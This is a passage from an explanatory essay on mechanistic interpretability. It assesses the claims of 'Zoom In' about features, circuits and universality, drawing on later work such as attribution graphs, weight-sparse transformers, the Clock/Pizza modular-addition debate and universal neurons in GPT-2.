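A similar shortcut affects the curve circuit. InceptionV1 first uses a 1×1 convolution to combine the previous layer's channels into a smaller set, called a bottleneck, and then applies a 5×5 convolution to that set. The grids in "Zoom In" show the product of the two sets of weights, ignoring the ReLU between them. Suppose an early neuron has a weight of −1 to a bottleneck channel, which has a weight of −2 to the later neuron. The product is +2, so the grid shows excitation. But if nothing else activates the channel, ReLU sets it to 0 and the later neuron receives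 nothing from it.

"Zoom In" also sets aside a long tail of small weights from other features. The hand-written curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* give some idea of how much these weights matter. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to the curve detectors. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters and approximates the original detectors on drawn curves, but it lacks their robustness to colour and texture, so some of the omitted weights probably help with photographs.

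### Dog heads and the editing test

The essay's more ambitious example is a four-layer circuit for detecting dog heads. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to them. Over three layers it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast. In the last step, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Because of the mutual inhibition, the circuit somewhat resembles the logical operation XOR ("one or the other, but not both").

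The positions of the weights fit this account. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions for the two pathways, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. A cruder method could have been enough, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Some parts of a head, however, influence the later detectors without passing through either pathway.

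"Zoom In" proposes a test for interpretations like this one. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, and for a small enough circuit they can work out the prediction mathematically. Olah described one such edit in his talk, in which his team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

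The network's errors were on animals facing right, which is evidence against a detector for jumbled parts, since such a detector would not be expected to fail on one direction in particular. Errors in general would be weak evidence, because removing any useful neuron is likely to reduce accuracy. The edit does not test the mutual inhibition between the pathways. One could test that by cutting only the negative weights between them and checking whether each pathway begins to respond to heads facing the wrong way.

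One early reader doubted that such separable steps were typical, citing the success of very deep residual networks. Each layer in these networks adds an adjustment to a running total instead of replacing it. The reader thought this looked more like continuous reshaping of the data than a sequence of decisions a person could follow.

The objection does expose a limit in the essay's definition of a circuit, which covers only connections between features in adjacent layers. In a residual network, a layer's output can reach any later layer directly. But gradual adjustment doesn't rule out readable parts. Cammarata found the neurons of his InceptionV1 replacement easier to interpret, even though it had residual connections. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced curve detectors back to line detectors in a vision transformer, which also has residual connections,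 but used a simplified substitute for the network.

### Attribution graphs

Attention layers in language models add another complication because they move information between positions in the text. In an early success, researchers explained induction heads, first in small attention-only transformers. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it.

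In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented a method for tracing circuits in much larger models. They regarded MLP neurons as too polysemantic to use directly, so they trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the layers' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts.

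To study one prompt, the researchers correct the substitute so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They add error terms for whatever the features missed and fix the attention patterns to those of the original. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions, each an earlier feature's activation times a weight. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these contributions as edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

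Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

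Other predictions were less exact. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed features, the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

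Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some attempts fail because the method does not explain attention patterns. For example, when Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

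An attribution graph's nodes belong to the substitute model and its edges apply to a single prompt, so the graph is not a circuit in the original weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat these graphs as hypotheses about the original model, which have to be tested with interventions.

The substitute has weights that hold for every prompt. The weight between two features is the product of the directions that one writes to the residual stream and the direction that the other reads, much as in the glossary's formula. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never fire together can have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. They got a more sensible list of connections by also considering how strongly the features fire together on real text, which means reading the circuit from data as well as weights. This correction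 handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. Inhibition is essential to both the curve circuit and the dog-head circuit.

### Circuits without a substitute

Another approach is to train a model whose own weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

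One task is to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could follow all of it:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where this value determines the closing mark.

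In a second circuit, the model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would misjudge the nesting depth in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a stronger result than explaining behaviour the researchers had already seen.

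In weight-sparse transformers, the circuits do lie in the model's own weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. But "Zoom In" made its claim about ordinarily trained networks. These results show that a transformer can have readable circuits, but leave open whether most transformers do.

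Gao and colleagues also describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They have not yet kept circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple. Their preliminary work on explaining existing dense models involves training a sparse model to imitate the dense one, which again produces a substitute for the original.

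Arora and colleagues used the MLP neurons of an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, as circuit nodes. Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionary features partly because they measured an MLP layer's output, after the layer's last weights had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the neurons' remaining disadvantage.

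Their main test was whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". When the researchers froze all but about 200 neurons at their average activations, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. Freezing only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. In the Dallas task, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

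The nodes of these circuits are parts of the original network, but the edges depend on the input as well as the weights. Arora and colleagues calculate the edges for particular inputs, after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations, so two neurons may be strongly connected in one sentence and hardly at all in another. These circuits are closer to what "Zoom In" described than attribution graphs are, but one still can't read a general algorithm from the weights. Knowing which 200 neurons control a verb also doesn't explain how they control it.

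### Is there only one circuit to find?

Several different parts of a network can each reproduce the same behaviour, so finding one that does is not enough to show that it is *the* mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR on two inputs, each 0 or 1. The researchers found 85 different circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

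They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Each match had passed a causal test, in which the researchers changed the network's internal values and compared the effect with the algorithm's prediction. Intervention experiments therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation either.

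The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because this left less of the network unused. That is mildly encouraging for real models, which must perform many tasks with the same weights.

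XOR is also unusually easy to reproduce, because it has only four possible inputs. A rival explanation of the curve detectors would have to fit far more observations, including the rotated weights. If two separate circuits can each do a job alone, removing one leaves the behaviour intact. Gao and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both checked that disabling their circuits destroyed the behaviour. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail that test. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts a circuit leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

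The nodes of the curve circuit depend on whether one counts the ten curve neurons or the loop of orientations they sample, though the weights are not in dispute. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) takes the second view and captures every orientation with one multi-dimensional block. The circuit then has one node where "Zoom In" has ten, and the edges change too. This difference is harmless if the aim is to predict or control the network, since both descriptions may do that equally well, but it matters more if features are supposed to be *the* fundamental units.

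Particular circuits count as findings, but later researchers have generally been careful to treat the general claims about features and circuits as working assumptions that guide their search. Méloux and colleagues list two "key assumptions" of mechanistic interpretability: that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour, and that a sparse part of the network carries it out. They cite some support for both, such as the finding that removing much of a network often doesn't greatly harm its performance. Lindsey and colleagues "hypothesize" that features are the basic units of computation and concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

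In 2020, "Zoom In" compared interpretability to the fields without a paradigm described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, where researchers do not yet agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, including "Zoom In" co-author Olah, still called the field "pre-paradigmatic".

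## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

The third claim of "Zoom In" is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The more widely this holds, the more of the essay's findings about InceptionV1 apply to other networks.

By 2020, researchers already accepted that the first layer of a network trained on natural photographs will contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be unsurprising if those recurred too. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which fire where fine detail borders a smooth area, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four networks with different designs. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs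 of places, instead of ImageNet.

"Zoom In" called this evidence anecdotal. The evidence also covers only the easiest cases, since almost any collection of photographs contains curves and blurred backgrounds. A detector for dog heads would be much less useful to a network that classifies pictures of places.

Olah and colleagues wrote that to demonstrate universality properly, researchers would first have to characterise several features carefully and show that these features form in many models. They would then have to find matching features over several layers of each model and show that the same structure of weights connects them. For curve detectors, this would mean finding the same curve-shaped band of positive weights in many networks.

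### Why correlation is not enough

A quicker method is to show two networks the same images and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. "Zoom In" objects that two quite different features can be correlated in this way, such as a fur texture detector and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies.

Suppose that each detector outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 show dogs and make both detectors fire, 10 show fur rugs and make only the fur detector fire, and the other 890 make neither fire. The correlation between the two detectors is 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the ten rug photographs, the correlation would be 1, even though the detectors respond to different things.

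The essay acknowledged earlier research on this question, which is also called "convergent learning". In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. They matched each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3, so some features recurred almost exactly and others had no counterpart. The average match was poorest in the fourth layer.

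Some matches became much worse when Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner. They suggested that networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same subject. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and another with five, the sixth neuron has no partner, even though both networks may represent the same information about faces. They also concluded, more broadly, that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspaces but divide them up differently. This partly fits "Zoom In", which allowed features to be directions rather than neurons. But a subspace contains infinitely many directions, so a shared subspace doesn't show that both networks use the same directions within it.

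### A counterpart in the mouse brain

If artificial networks converge on the same features, brains might share them. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding more of them would have proved little. Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in biology would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

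Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in mice that were looking at photographs, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that were as different from one another as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image.

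For many neurons, these images divided the patch of the visual field that the neuron responds to into two parts. In one part, the neuron responded to any crop of a particular texture, and in the other it required a fixed pattern. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the textured part. The researchers also tested the predictive network, but not the mice, on photographs of birds in which they had replaced the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and angles. The network predicted that 99.1% of neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary. The stripes on either side of that boundary differed only in width for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

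Ding and colleagues write that their finding "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The main resemblance is strong, because both kinds of unit prefer fine detail on one side and coarser patterns on the other, and both seem useful for finding the edges of objects. The method also did not assume such a feature in advance, which is encouraging. But the mouse neurons tolerate shifts on one side only, which the description of the artificial detectors does not include, and many also respond to differences in angle. Applying the same procedure to InceptionV1's detectors would show whether they share this one-sided tolerance. Even a perfect match between the features would leave open whether mice and networks construct them in the same way.

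### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have often used modular addition to compare circuits. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task is simple enough to analyse completely, and studies of it produced what looked like a counterexample to universality.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. In the two networks they examined most closely, the numbers lay on circles, as earlier researchers had also found. The two networks then seemed to use these circles differently. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, the two methods work like this:

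- **Clock** adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.
- **Pizza** finds the midpoint between the two numbers and doubles its angle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees as seen from the centre, and doubling this gives 30 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, and doubling this gives 390 degrees, which is 1 again.

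Pizza works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. But midpoints near the centre are hard to read. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, but that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26. The midpoint of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is exactly at the centre, so the method gives no answer for them. The networks used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, and they also combined several circles with the numbers in different orders.

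Clock requires the network to multiply values from its two inputs, which attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, using two measurements to tell the methods apart. In Pizza, the network's confidence in the right answer should depend on the distance between the two inputs. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence), the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. Pizza's output is also equally sensitive to changes in either input's representation, while Clock's generally isn't. This symmetry was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

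As the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Many trained networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks met the strict criterion for circular representations, as did about 12% or less of the deeper ones.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. For every pair of inputs, they plotted the weighted sums, before ReLU, of all the first-layer neurons that use the same circle. In both kinds of network the points formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Adding two points on a circle, which is the first step of Pizza, produces this shape. Zhong and colleagues had trained and published the "Clock" network used in this comparison.

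The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. In both kinds, neurons tended to fire most when the two inputs were nearly equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that if each neuron's sum consists of one cosine wave for each input, and the waves meet certain symmetry conditions, the first layer can form a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut) but not the shape that Clock needs. Another design, which received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, did form a torus. Because a disc is a flattened projection of a torus, they regard all these networks as using versions of one solution.

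Zhong and colleagues studied how the outputs depend on the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly studied the shape of the representations inside the network. The shared disc is good evidence against the idea that standard transformers simply add angles. But two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently later, which could explain why their outputs scored differently. Neither paper provides the match between weights that "Zoom In" asked for. The theorem also may not cover the many networks whose representations were not circular.

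Part of the disagreement is about how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it, which is a looser standard than learning identical shapes. Méloux and colleagues could fit two different algorithms perfectly to a single small network, so different descriptions of two networks don't always mean that the networks differ.

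### Neurons that recur in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the matching experiment on a larger scale. The researchers used five replicas of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the replicas and looked for each neuron's best match in each of the other four models.

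With so many candidates, some neurons will match well by chance. The researchers therefore also measured how well each neuron matched random combinations of another model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (about 1.3%) passed this test, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

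The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current word, and another to medical text. They were normally inactive but occasionally fired strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early in training, more than 80% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, and removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

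These models differed only in their seeds, so Gurnee and colleagues regarded their result as a rough upper limit on what to expect from models that differ more. For individual neurons, that limit is low, and far below Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the signals from neurons in a modern model have one main function. The models and standards are too different for a direct comparison, but the two findings are compatible, because two networks could both consist mostly of readable neurons and still divide the same subject matter among their neurons differently, as with the five and six neurons for faces.

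### Features that match after a rotation

Researchers can look for shared features in a transformer's residual stream as well as in its neurons. The stream's individual coordinates have no special role. Rotating all the directions in the stream together, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models may therefore store the same features along different directions.

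For example, suppose one model represents dogs along (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The second pair of directions is the first pair rotated by about 53 degrees. Someone who looks for dogs along (1, 0) in the second model gets 0.6 for a dog and −0.8 for a car. Rotating the second model's activations back by the same angle corrects both readings.

McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) tested this idea on nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed, and on a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model mostly failed on the others. In the later layers of Pythia, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models at each location, the same autoencoder captured 85–99%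 of the variance.

But good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also captured 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A better test is whether the same dictionary feature fires on the same text in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between firings was close to zero before the rotation and only 0.25–0.44 after it. McCann applied one dictionary to both models, so the low correlation can't be due to dictionaries differing between training runs.

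Two of McCann's results are hard to reconcile. In Pythia's middle layers, at least 99% of the features in one model's dictionary had a fairly similar direction in another's without any rotation. McCann also reports that the fitted rotations look completely random, but a random rotation should have moved those directions apart. McCann's explanation is that the autoencoders are aligned between models in the part that writes features but not in the part that reads them. Yet both parts operate in the same space, so a rotation should affect them equally.

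Some evidence suggests that features also carry over between models of different sizes. McCann reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) transferred dictionaries from small language models to larger ones, using a more flexible mapping than a rotation. This substantially reduced the compute needed to train the larger dictionaries.

### Representations, features and circuits

The broadest form of agreement between networks is between their whole representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis about this kind of agreement in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as the idea that independently trained models tend to develop similar internal representations, often close to a standard form that the task determines. Researchers usually test it by measuring overall similarity, such as whether two networks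 place the same inputs close together. Two representations can agree in this sense even if one is rotated relative to the other.

This kind of agreement doesn't show that individual features match. Li and colleagues' networks shared subspaces but not the neurons that spanned them, and McCann's rotation aligned activations much better than it aligned the firing of particular features. Even when features match, the circuits may differ. Two networks could both have curve detectors but build them from different parts. The Clock and Pizza networks started from the same circles, but their outputs had different patterns.

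McCann's bracket models were similar at some levels but very different at others. Most pairs of models gave nearly identical outputs, and a rotation aligned their activations almost perfectly. But even after a search for the best alignment, their weights differed by hundreds of times the threshold McCann had set in advance. The effects of disabling components in one model predicted the effects in another only moderately well, with correlations of 0.52–0.69.

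In their survey, Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak and strong universality. In the weak form, models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation but may encode them differently. In the strong form, the representations themselves converge. They find the weak form better supported, because similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. Induction heads are a well-known example. Support for the strong form comes mostly from similarity measures, and they cite two 2026 studies that found those results fragile.

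The universality claim in "Zoom In" requires more than weak universality, because analogous circuits should have the same structure of weights between matching features. But it doesn't require entire representations to converge, so it could be true of curve detectors and induction heads in networks that otherwise have little in common.

### If universality fails

Olah and colleagues wrote that if the universality claim were false, it would not be "completely fatal" to research on circuits, unlike if either of the other two claims were false. Researchers would have nothing to study if features were meaningless or circuits unreadable. But if features and circuits only differed between networks, an explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors would still be correct for InceptionV1, and researchers could still test it by editing the weights.

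Whether universality holds affects which research is worth doing. If it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up most of what they found in a new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. "Zoom In" compared this second case to anatomy in a world where every species had a completely unrelated body plan, so few people would study any animals besides humans and some domestic ones. It also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others afresh for each one.

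By the same reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that when models share less, spending months studying one circuit by hand makes less sense and automated methods become more useful. In 2020, starting again with each new model would have meant repeating thousands of hours of human work. Now that AI agents can write and test descriptions of neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, a lack of universality would be a less serious obstacle than it was then.
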